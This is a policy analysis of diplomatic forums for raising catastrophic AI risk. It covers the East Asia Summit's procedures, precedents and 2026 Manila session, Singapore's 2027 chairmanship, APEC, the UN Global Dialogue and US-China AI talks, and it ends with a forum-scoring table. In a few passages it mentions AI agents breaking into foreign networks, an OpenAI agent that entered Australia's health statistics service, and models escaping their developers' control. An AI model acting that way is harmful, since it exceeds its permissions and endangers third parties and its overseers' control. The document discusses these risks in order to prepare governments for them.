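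## Bringing the question to the East Asia Summit

South Korea also belongs to the East Asia Summit but cannot chair it, because only ASEAN states can. The same rule excludes the United States, China and Russia. A government outside ASEAN that wants leaders to discuss catastrophic AI risk there needs a Southeast Asian partner early in the year.

### How a text reaches the leaders

The ASEAN chair normally passes each year to the next member in alphabetical order. The chair runs all of ASEAN's meetings that year, including the East Asia Summit, drafts the chair's statement and can invite guests. In 2025 Malaysia had the presidents of Brazil and South Africa brief the leaders as chairs of the BRICS group of emerging economies and the G20 respectively, according to the *Chairman's Statement of the 20th East Asia Summit* (2025). As chair in 2027, Singapore could invite a briefing from the British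 prime minister, who will then hold the G20 presidency, or from a scientist on the UN's AI panel.

Most of the negotiating takes place in Jakarta, where ASEAN has its secretariat and its member states keep ambassadors to the organization. The ambassadors of the East Asia Summit countries work through the drafts together. Senior officials from the capitals meet before July to review progress, the foreign ministers meet in July, and the leaders hold a single session in the autumn.

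When the foreign ministers met in Manila on 23 July 2026, the two texts that leaders would adopt in November already had titles. The ministers noted both and thanked the ambassadors in Jakarta for their work on them, according to the *Chair's Statement of the 16th East Asia Summit Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). A sponsor who first raises AI in July is therefore probably too late for that year. Negotiations over wording can continue much longer. In *Outcomes of the ASEAN-related Summit Meetings* (2025), the Ambassador of Japan to ASEAN described travelling to Kuala Lumpur before the October 2025 summits to negotiate the outcome documents.

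| Stage | When in 2026 | What a sponsor needs by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ambassadors' group in Jakarta | First half of the year | A short draft and at least one ASEAN co-sponsor |
| Senior officials' meeting | Before July | Comments from every capital |
| Foreign ministers' meeting | 23 July | A title that ministers can note |
| Final negotiations | The days before the summit | Only a few disputed words |
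| Leaders' session | 17 November | No objection from any of the nineteen members |

The members also share a work programme, the Plan of Action for 2024-2028. In their Kuala Lumpur Declaration of October 2025, East Asia Summit leaders promised to carry it out through joint activities and projects. The ministers' statement of July 2026 lists fourteen areas of work under the plan, including finance, food security and tourism, but none for technology. AI comes under economic cooperation, along with trade rules and help for small businesses.

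A sponsor can raise AI risks under the existing headings. The misuse of AI to make a biological weapon fits under "Health, Including Pandemic Diseases", and an AI system that breaks into foreign networks fits under "Peace and Security". Officials will also need to write a new plan for the years after 2028, probably under Thailand's chairmanship if the usual order holds. A sponsor could reasonably ask for that plan to include a separate area of work on AI.

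### Getting a statement adopted

If Australia wanted a leaders' statement on preparing for serious AI incidents, it would first look for ASEAN co-sponsors. Southeast Asian governments are wary of outsiders who use ASEAN's meetings to pursue their own rivalries. Singapore has the technical expertise, while Vietnam or Indonesia could approach Moscow more easily than Australia can. The co-sponsors would circulate a draft in Jakarta in the spring. Each ambassador would send it home, where the foreign, technology and defence ministries might all want changes.

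Any member can block the text, so Australia would have to clear it with Laos and Timor-Leste as carefully as with China. A small government may hold up a draft simply because nobody in its capital works on AI. A co-sponsor can often solve this by offering a briefing before the deadline for comments.

A workshop is an easier way to start. In December 2024 Malaysia and Australia invited officials and academics from the member countries to Jakarta to discuss how ASEAN's meetings could help prevent conflicts and manage crises. Nine months later Malaysia, Australia and Indonesia hosted a second workshop in Malaysia, where officials moved on to concrete recommendations. A similar pair of workshops on AI would let a sponsor find out which governments object, and why, before anyone has to take a position on a text.

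#### Disaster preparedness, 2025

East Asia Summit leaders adopted a statement on disaster preparedness in Kuala Lumpur on 27 October 2025. It was about "anticipatory action", which means acting on a forecast, for example by moving people and releasing money before a typhoon arrives. The leaders wanted local communities to play a larger part in this. They recalled earlier statements on disasters from 2009 and 2014, according to Eastern Mirror's *East Asia Summit 2025 countries reaffirm commitment to localised anticipatory action* (2025), so no government had to accept a new subject.

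The commitments were mild. Members agreed only to explore national guidelines or other arrangements, including money set aside in advance, that would let officials decide quickly, the Lokmat Times reported. The statement led to a roundtable and scenario exercise on how to put it into practice, which the Philippines and Australia held in Bandung, Indonesia, on 10 July 2026. The ambassadors' group and experts from the member countries looked for gaps and for ways to work together. The foreign ministers welcomed the exercise in their statement less than two weeks later.

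A sponsor could follow the same sequence for AI, with an exercise in which an AI agent built by a company in one member state attacks hospitals in another. If officials found that several countries had nobody to call, the exercise would have been worthwhile.

The disaster statement also helps answer the objection that AI catastrophe is hypothetical, because all nineteen members have endorsed preparing for harm before it occurs. The comparison is far from perfect, since typhoons hit the region every year and don't make governments suspicious of each other, as AI development can.

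#### Epidemics, 2020

Russia and China helped lead the 2020 statement on preventing and responding to epidemics, together with Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand. The United States did not block it, even though Donald Trump was blaming China for the COVID-19 pandemic and withdrawing from the World Health Organization. This is the best evidence that the three powers can agree in this forum on a danger that kills many people. However, the pandemic was already under way, so nobody had to be persuaded that the danger was real.

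The follow-up was poor. Five years later, the East Asia Summit chair's statement still called for "more practical activities" to implement the text. The section on health and pandemic diseases in the ministers' statement of July 2026 covers only mental health.

A sponsor worried about biological misuse could propose reviving the 2020 statement and adding a passage on AI. Russia and China would be extending a text they had led, and the United States could link the proposal to Trump's offer to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. The proposal would not cover loss of control, which needs a different starting point.

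#### Digital security, 2015 and 2018

The leaders adopted their first statement on the security of information and communications technologies in 2015. In it, members decided they should try to strengthen national and regional stability in this field, according to EU Cyber Direct's *EAS Statement on Issues Related to Security*. In 2018 they adopted a second statement, on deepening cooperation and on the security of the digital economy.

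The foreign ministers were still citing both texts in July 2026, almost eleven years and three changes of US president after the first. Because of these repeated citations, a sponsor need not argue that digital dangers belong in the forum, though they do not show that anybody's networks are safer. The ministers mentioned the 2018 statement in the same paragraph as AI, so a sponsor could present a proposal on reporting AI incidents as a way to implement that statement.

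### What members have said about AI

The summit has never adopted a leaders' statement on AI. The subject appears only in a few phrases in long documents that the chair issued in its own name.

| Text | Where AI appears | What it contains on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's statement, October 2025 | Energy technology; the digital economy | Support for "AI safety and governance" |
| Foreign ministers' chair's statement, July 2026 | Online scams; the digital economy; emerging technologies | A note of the importance of AI safety and governance |
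| Leaders' declaration and scam statement, November 2026 | No mention reported | None reported |

The 2025 statement has 59 paragraphs and covers AI safety in part of one sentence, in the economic section. The same sentence supports AI development, innovation and growth, small businesses' use of digital tools, and partnerships on digital skills. It does not mention severe harm or human control.

The foreign ministers used nearly the same sentence in July 2026 but changed its structure. They still "supported" AI development and growth, but they only noted the importance of AI safety and governance, which is weaker in diplomatic language. The change would suit the Trump administration, but there is no evidence that American officials asked for it. The ministers also moved digital skills, which hardly anybody opposes teaching, into the weaker half of the sentence, so the drafters may simply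 have been tidying up a long list.

Elsewhere the ministers said more about AI than the leaders had in 2025. They listed it among the technologies that online scam networks increasingly use, and said members should work together more closely on it as an emerging technology. In the section on finance, they encouraged members to identify the risks of a digital financial crisis in the region's banking and payment systems. A sponsor could raise AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks under that heading, using the same argument as in the G20's finance track.

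The ministers also welcomed practical measures in the South China Sea to reduce "the risk of accidents, misunderstandings and miscalculation". Those are also the main dangers when armed forces put AI into ships, drones and command systems. Officials could use the same phrase for military AI without mentioning the South China Sea or anyone's claims there.

### The Manila summit of November 2026

The leaders' session in Manila began at 3:30 p.m. on 17 November and lasted about two hours, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *東アジア首脳会議、首相がホルムズ海峡の自由な航行を要求* (2026), a Japanese report based on the prime minister's office's account. Split equally, that time would have given each of the nineteen delegations just over six minutes. The leaders discussed the Strait of Hormuz, Ukraine, the South China Sea, Taiwan, North Korea, Myanmar and organised crime. The report does not list AI among the subjects.

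President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines did not list AI either. In his opening remarks, he proposed cooperation on matters ranging from maritime affairs and energy to health and education, according to *Marcos urges East Asian unity amid geopolitical tensions* (Oliquino, 2026). The meeting then continued behind closed doors, so a leader may have raised AI briefly in remarks that have not been published.

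#### The two adopted texts

The leaders' declaration is about the role of the summit itself. In it, the leaders reaffirmed the summit's founding principles, promised to carry out the Plan of Action and called for open trade routes, secure energy supplies and the protection of undersea cables and pipelines. Lee Brago (2026) reported in *ASEAN leaders, 8 dialogue partners commit to UNCLOS* that they also committed to international law, particularly the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The declaration does not name the South China Sea, the Strait of Hormuz or Ukraine.

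The second text covers online scams. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia staffed partly by trafficked workers. The leaders encouraged police, financial regulators and telecommunications authorities to discuss ways to share information and, where needed, to investigate together. They also agreed to cooperate in tracing and freezing the proceeds and dismantling the compounds.

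The Japanese report on the two texts does not mention AI. *Southeast Asian leaders, with US and Chinese counterparts, will renew alarm* (Gomez, 2026) quotes the draft of the scam statement, in which the leaders referred to criminals' use of "digital and other advanced technologies". That phrase covers AI without naming it, although the foreign ministers had named AI in July. On this evidence, the summit's result on AI was at most an indirect reference to its use in fraud.

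The scam statement still shows what kind of subject members can agree on. Scams have cost people from Asia to the United States billions of dollars, so nearly every leader faced angry voters or embarrassed police. The remedies needed no new institution, and no government had to admit fault. The telephone contacts that police and regulators set up against fraud could also help in a large AI-enabled cyberattack, if members agreed to use them for that.

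#### Who came

The presidents of the United States, China and Russia were absent from the session, according to Jiji Press's *Philippine Calls for Stronger Cooperation at East Asia Summit* (2026), which did not name the American or Chinese delegates. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov led the Russian delegation, as Sputnik's *Lavrov Will Head Russian Delegation at East Asian Summit in Manila* (2026) had announced.

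Trump's absence is the most telling, because he was in Manila that day (CNA, *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit*, 2026). The United States and ASEAN held a separate summit on the same date and adopted ten principles on how governments and companies should fight online scams (Nuval, *Adoption of anti-scam principles key outcome of ASEAN-US Summit*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was due to accompany Trump to the East Asia Summit (Karymova, *Сергей Лавров прибыл в Манилу на Восточноазиатский саммит*, Vesti, 2026), so he was the obvious person to take Trump's place.

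Xi Jinping's absence is less significant, because China usually sends its premier, currently Li Qiang. Li announced the proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, so he knows the subject well. Lavrov will also represent Russia at the G20 in Miami, so much of a sponsor's work to prepare him for one forum will also serve for the other. But he came to Manila with a different priority. Kommersant reported that the Russian foreign ministry wanted to discuss the risks it sees in Western efforts to bring NATO's military power into Asia.

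At a separate meeting in Manila that day, Japan announced a new partnership with ASEAN on the safety and security of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). Southeast Asian governments are evidently willing to work on the subject. Japan found it easier to work on it in a meeting without the United States, China or Russia, and a sponsor who wants those three involved will have to explain why the extra difficulty is worthwhile.

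### How the summit fails

#### The deadlock of 2024

The October 2024 summit in Vientiane, chaired by Laos, ended without the joint statement its members had negotiated. An American official told Reuters that ASEAN had presented a final draft for members to take or leave, and that the United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea and India could accept it but China and Russia could not. According to the official, the main problem was a reference to the law of the sea that went further than the previous year's but took no side in any particular dispute.

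Lavrov blamed the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, saying they had persistently tried to turn the declaration into a purely political statement.

Both accounts attribute the failure to political language rather than practical cooperation, but they differ over who was being unreasonable. The 2026 declaration supports this explanation, since China and Russia accepted a reference to the same convention in a text that named no dispute. A sponsor should therefore keep AI in a separate statement, because a paragraph on AI safety in a general declaration can be lost to an unrelated quarrel about the sea or Ukraine.

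Laos still issued a chair's statement in 2024 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). Its paragraph on digital security refers to the 2015 leaders' statement, so the older agreement remained in use in a year when members could not agree on a new one.

#### A crowded agenda and a small staff

Proposals at the East Asia Summit are neglected far more often than they are deadlocked. The ASEAN meetings in Manila produced more than a hundred documents, according to Chinese Commercial News's *東盟峰會交出百多份成果文件* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended five summits on the day of the East Asia Summit. A leader on such a schedule will mostly read out what officials have prepared, so a sponsor has to persuade those officials months earlier.

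The summit has also had little room for new subjects. In both 2025 and 2026, the leaders adopted two texts, one about the summit itself and one on a practical subject, which was disasters in 2025 and scams in 2026. An AI statement in 2027 may have to compete with energy, food or health for a single place.

The summit has few staff to follow up on what leaders adopt. It has no secretariat and relies on a small unit within the ASEAN Secretariat, which leaders said in 2025 they wanted to strengthen. The unit can circulate papers and keep records, but it has no authority to check whether governments have kept their promises. In practice, follow-up depends on individual members, such as the Philippines and Australia, which organised the exercise in Bandung. A sponsor should therefore name the host, month and budget of the first activity before leaders adopt the text.

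### Is a modest forum an advantage?

Supporters of the East Asia Summit can point out that it threatens nobody. The Trump administration's main complaint about UN texts on AI is that they lead to centralised control, and a yearly meeting with a handful of staff could not centralise anything. China and Russia have both led work at the summit. Its host, ASEAN, is not a rival of the United States, China or Russia, and ASEAN's members want the forum to matter. In Manila, Vietnam's prime minister, Le Minh Hung, called for the summit to become a pillar of peace, stability and strategic trust, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Thủ tướng Lê Minh Hưng* (2026).

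The membership suits the subject fairly well too. Besides the United States and China, it includes Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip industry, and Malaysia and Singapore, which host many data centres. Five of the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, set up in 2024, belong to the summit: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

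Critics reply that governments find the forum easy because so little depends on it. Their best evidence is the epidemic statement, which members agreed on in the middle of a pandemic, when they had every reason to act. Five years later, leaders were still asking for practical activities. The presidents' absence in Manila also supports their view, since Trump would probably have stayed for the meeting if leaders saw the summit as a place to settle serious matters.

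Europe is also missing from the East Asia Summit. The European Union has the most extensive law on general-purpose AI models, Britain and France have organised much of the diplomacy on AI safety, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Canada, where Yoshua Bengio works, is not a member either. If the summit wrote its own technical standards for AI, companies might face one set in Asia and another in Europe.

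How much these criticisms matter depends on what the sponsor wants. The critics are right that the summit could not enforce limits on frontier AI or apply them to European companies. They are less persuasive about emergency contacts and joint exercises. Chinese and American officials can exchange emergency contacts without European officials present, and the meeting's low profile may make this easier. A sponsor who secures these measures should describe them as preparation rather than AI governance.

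### Singapore's year in 2027

Singapore is probably the best chair for a sponsor to work with. In April 2025 it brought together more than a hundred AI researchers, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities groups the research into three tasks: assessing how dangerous a system is, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them once they are in use. The third task includes ways to monitor a system and intervene if it goes wrong, so it deals directly with loss of control.

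The document also explains why competitors might cooperate. Rival aircraft makers share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry, and some AI safety research may benefit every developer without giving any of them a lead. The argument is stronger for methods of testing and monitoring than for research that also makes models more capable, which companies and governments have good reason to keep to themselves.

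The researchers took part as individuals, and "consensus" here means agreement on what to study. No government took on any obligation, so a sponsor should not quote the document as Chinese or American policy. Diplomats can still use it as a starting point, because Chinese and American scientists have already described loss of control as a technical problem in words both could accept.

Singapore's AI safety institute has also led joint tests of AI models with partners that include Japan, South Korea and Australia. Singapore could demonstrate this kind of testing to the other members, which may persuade a sceptical official more readily than a speech. ASEAN leaders agreed in 2025 to set up their own AI safety network, so Singapore can present the subject as an existing ASEAN concern rather than one that outsiders brought in.

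Singapore's last turn as host is encouraging. Leaders adopted five statements in 2018, according to ASEAN's *East Asia Summit (EAS)*, including the second statement on digital security and one on how to use, store and move radioactive materials, nuclear ones among them, without accidents or theft. The recent habit of taking up one practical subject a year is therefore not a rule. The nuclear statement is also a useful precedent, because members agreed on wording about a civilian technology that could cause great harm in the wrong hands.

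Russia may be the hardest member for Singapore to persuade. Singapore was the only ASEAN state to impose its own sanctions on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Moscow put it on a list of unfriendly countries. Vietnam and Indonesia led the epidemic statement with Russia and would be better placed to present an AI draft to Moscow. Singapore also inherits the unfinished negotiations on a code of conduct for the South China Sea, which may preoccupy China. If those go badly, Chinese officials may have little patience for a second difficult text.

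A sponsor should approach Singapore now, agree on co-sponsors over the winter and have a draft in Jakarta by the spring. The foreign ministers should then be able to note the title of an AI statement when they meet in Singapore in 2027, probably in July. The G20 meets in Manchester in late November. The East Asia Summit leaders usually meet earlier than that, so Britain could quote the result in Manchester.

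If one member rejects the statement, Singapore can still issue a text on AI in its own name. Malaysia did this on another subject with the *Chairman's Statement of the Twentieth East Asia Summit on Inclusivity and Sustainability* (2025), alongside its general summary of the meeting. Singapore could use the text to announce a first AI incident exercise and invite all the members, including the one that objected.

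## Choosing between these forums, other meetings and direct talks

An incident exercise led by Singapore would overlap with work the United States and China have begun on their own. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which is more than the Security Council, the G20 or the East Asia Summit has produced on the subject. A sponsor has to decide what a larger forum would add and whether one of the many other meetings on AI would be more suitable.

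### Other meetings that include all three powers

#### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 UN members, as well as companies, researchers and campaign groups. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where human oversight was one of four themes. Tanner and colleagues report that the preparations drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A sponsor who raises catastrophic risk there can expect many governments to ask first about access to the technology.

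All three powers can attend the Dialogue, but the United States took part only at working level in Geneva. Its speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, talked mainly about adoption and growth. The General Assembly also limited the Dialogue to non-military AI, which excludes nuclear command.

The Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027, is the last the Assembly has scheduled. It coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The session's co-chairs are supposed to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI, which is the closest the Dialogue comes to negotiating a text.

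The scientific panel may be more useful to a sponsor than the Dialogue. It has a three-year remit, and its next annual report will appear in time for New York. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. A diplomat can therefore quote the panel on loss of control without having to defend a proposal for a new UN body. The United States is still wary of the panel and voted against appointing its members in February 2026, when 117 states voted in favour.

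#### APEC

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 member economies, including the three powers and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and has no seat in the other forums discussed here. APEC leaders can adopt a declaration only if every member agrees, as Esguerra (2025) noted in *PBBM, APEC leaders adopt ‘Gyeongju Declaration’ on AI, growth*. In 2025 they endorsed an APEC AI Initiative, which focuses on spreading the technology and the skills to use it.

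APEC's great advantage in 2026 was that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin all attended its summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. None of them had joined the East Asia Summit session in Manila two days earlier. In Shenzhen they also held three-way talks for more than an hour. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) gives nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine as the subjects.

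The summit was less promising on AI itself. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese hosts had planned an initiative on AI development and a workshop on AI literacy for APEC's digital meetings in July, and neither title suggests much interest in severe harm. One test of what Shenzhen achieved is whether its text on AI mentions human control as well as growth and skills.

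APEC is an economic forum, but its leaders have addressed security before. They adopted a statement on terrorism in Shanghai in October 2001, five weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. Vietnam will host in 2027 and could propose a similar statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks, though it would have a harder time persuading the other members without a comparable shock.

#### Defence ministers and nuclear powers

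ASEAN's defence ministers also meet their counterparts from the eight non-ASEAN members of the East Asia Summit. Working groups of military experts, including one on cyber security, operate under the ministers, and an ASEAN state and a non-ASEAN partner jointly lead each group. Australia or the United States could therefore help run talks on AI accidents at sea, although neither can chair the East Asia Summit. Unrelated disputes can disrupt the ministers' meetings as easily as the leaders' meetings. In 2015 the ministers abandoned a joint declaration because they could not agree whether to mention the South China Sea.

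The five permanent members of the Council are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their officials consult privately on nuclear risks. In January 2022 their leaders jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and the consultations have since continued mostly at a low level. They are well suited to discussing AI in nuclear command, since every participant has a nuclear command system to protect. They would not help with a civilian model that escapes its developer's control, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not take part.

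### Meetings that leave one of them out

The AI summits have done more than any other series to get governments to talk about catastrophic risk. But Britain did not invite Russia to the first, a "safety" summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and later hosts broadened the subject. France held an "action" summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an "impact" summit in New Delhi a year later. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. A sponsor can no longer assume that the series will concentrate on safety or that the United States will accept its texts.

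Specialists still use the summits to develop ideas that diplomats can take elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a New Delhi session where Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, singled out incident reporting as critical. He said 25 organisations in nine countries had already filed reports under a voluntary code that the G7 began. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, warned that turning science into policy takes time, citing the amount of testing needed to decide how far other aircraft should stay behind an Airbus A380. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

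The G7, which excludes China and Russia, discussed sharing information about AI incidents when its leaders met AI executives in June 2026. BRICS includes China and Russia but not the United States. In 2025, its leaders adopted a statement that called for the UN to have the central role in AI governance, which is close to what China and Russia already wanted.

In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project that will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. It may spread safety practices among countries that use Chinese models, and a sponsor with good relations in Beijing could suggest this. But the United States is not a member, so the organization cannot replace a forum that includes both countries.

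### Direct talks between the United States and China

#### One meeting, then a gap

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. Two years later they had still not resumed the talks, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

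The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial meetings on AI and national security for experts outside government since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these meetings with preparing the ground for Geneva. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that think tanks and universities had an informal network of such dialogues by September 2026. The dialogues are useful for testing wording, but participants cannot commit a government.

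#### What the 2026 meetings agreed

The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

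The first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi came to Washington days later, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents.

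*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would occur "in November". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

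They left out almost everything the channel would need to work in an emergency. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an AI agent from a Californian company breaks into a Chinese hospital network at night. The company may need hours to work out what its agent is doing. American officials would have to choose between calling at once, perhaps with little to report, and waiting until they are sure, when the warning may come too late. The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on whether the Chinese government can ask for the agent to be shut down.

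The September announcements did not limit how fast either country develops AI or provide for joint tests of models. This fits Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026), which said days before the summit that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst dangers might be possible.

#### The position on 6 December 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). His wording suggests the channel was not yet working. He also listed checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions as expected items on the American agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds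 Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that China's public summary mentioned neither. At that point the governments had not announced a date for the November round or said who would staff the channel.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. It also reports that Trump listed "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account contains no new agreement on AI and does not mention the November round, and it is unclear whether the two sides held that round.

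Trump described the result more generously. He told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Because the guardrails are undefined, his remark is best treated as a statement of goodwill, though it is still worth quoting to American diplomats who reject the whole subject.

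The two presidents have one more chance this year to make progress on AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that in September they confirmed they would meet at a summit in the United States, which means the G20 in Miami. A date for the next round of the AI dialogue, or a named office at each end of the channel, would be better evidence of progress than another warm statement.

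### Why not leave it to two countries?

The United States and China have most of the world's known AI computing power and nearly all of its leading developers. An agreement between the two governments on how to test a dangerous model would therefore cover nearly every leading developer, and no vote by the other 191 UN members could replace that agreement.

Small talks also have practical advantages. Officials can discuss a weakness in a model without telling 190 governments how to exploit it. They do not have to accept language on technology transfer in exchange for language on loss of control, or wait for comments from a ministry that has no AI specialist. The Trump administration, which rejects UN oversight of AI in principle, has also been willing to hold talks with Beijing.

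The results so far favour this approach. The Security Council's main meetings on AI since 2023 have produced no agreed text, while the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks and in September agreed on an incident channel. They had already agreed in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) calls the wider efforts mostly "disjointed and reactive". He runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which works to promote international cooperation, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they have achieved.

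#### Other countries bear the risk

A country with no frontier AI developer can still be the victim of another country's, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent entered its health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. A channel between the US and China would not have helped Australian officials, who needed a warning as much as Chinese officials would have.

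Third countries have a weaker claim to a say over how fast AI develops. Their governments disagree on safety, as the Geneva consultations showed, and few can offer the two leaders anything in return. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who campaigns for a slowdown, argued in New Delhi that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries. That holds only if these countries act together. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have more direct leverage because the chip industry depends on them, but none has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

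#### Direct talks stop when relations sour

This objection has the best evidence. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official session on AI. In that time, the Security Council held two formal meetings on the subject, and the General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue. American and Chinese officials spoke at the same meeting because someone else had convened it.

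The new talks look somewhat sturdier, because Trump and Xi still met three days after the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026. But the first AI session was part of the trade consultations, so the AI talks could end if the trade talks collapse. The trade truce expires in January 2027, although the presidents agreed to maintain it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the chip limits, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington may strain relations.

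However, a standing forum is a poor substitute for a working telephone line. Speeches in New York during those 28 months gave neither government anyone to call.

#### Russia matters for nuclear and biological dangers

An agreement on AI in nuclear command would clearly be incomplete without Russia. The case for including Russia in an agreement on AI and biological weapons is good but less clear. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that bans such weapons, and the United States believes Russia still has one, which Russia denies. But if the fear is that a frontier model will help a terrorist, the United States and China could do most of what is needed by making their own companies test for that risk. Russia's consent matters least for an agreement on loss of control, because Russia has no frontier developer.

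The November meeting of the three presidents also weakens this argument for large forums, because it showed that Trump and Xi can bring in Vladimir Putin without inviting anyone else.

The three replies justify using multilateral meetings to warn third countries, to give the two leaders somewhere to meet when they are not on speaking terms, and to include Russia in discussions of nuclear risks. They don't justify moving the technical work out of direct talks.

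The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how to combine direct talks with a wider forum. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference of other states. Those states won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree on a definition of a serious AI incident and then bring it to a wider forum, where Australia might insist that any country under attack also be warned. The idea already has backers, including Greminger, who supports a proposed global compact that would start with shared definitions of extreme risk.

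### Scoring the options

A sponsor can compare forums by asking five questions. The table applies them to the three main forums, as well as the UN Global Dialogue and the US-China talks, as of December 2026.

| | Are all three powers there at a senior level? | Who controls the agenda? | Can one state block? | What could it produce on AI in 2027? | Next opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | All three, usually ambassadors | The month's president, but any member can call a meeting | A text, but not a meeting | A briefing or a short text | Any month; Britain presides in April |
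| G20 | Yes, leaders or ministers | Britain | Yes | Agreed wording and incident reporting | Leaders meet in November |
| East Asia Summit | Yes, usually leaders or ministers | Singapore | Yes | A leaders' statement and an exercise | Leaders meet in the autumn |
| Global Dialogue | All three, but the US at working level | Two co-chairs | An agreed text, but not the discussion | A summary, perhaps common understandings | May |
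| US-China talks | No, Russia is absent | The two governments | Yes, either can stop the talks | A working incident channel | Trump and Xi meet in Miami; next AI round undated |

Each answer earns from 0 to 2 points:

- Presence earns 2 if leaders or ministers from all three usually come, 1 if all three attend but at least one normally sends someone more junior, and 0 if one is missing.
- Agenda earns 2 if the sponsor can put the subject on it alone and 1 if it has a seat but must persuade the chair. A sponsor with no seat should rule the forum out unless a member will act for it.
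- Blocking earns 2 if no single state can stop a discussion or a text, 1 if it can stop only the text, and 0 if it can keep the subject off the formal agenda as well.
- Product earns 2 for a practical arrangement, 1 for an agreed text and 0 for speeches alone.
- Timing earns 2 for an opening within six months that leaves time to prepare, 1 for a later or undated one, and 0 if there is none.

Only the agenda score depends on which state is asking. France is the example of a permanent Council member, and Malaysia is the example of a middle-sized Asian state that belongs to ASEAN but has no seat on the Council or in the G20.

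| | Presence | Blocking | Product | Timing | France: agenda | France: total | Malaysia: agenda | Malaysia: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | No seat | – |
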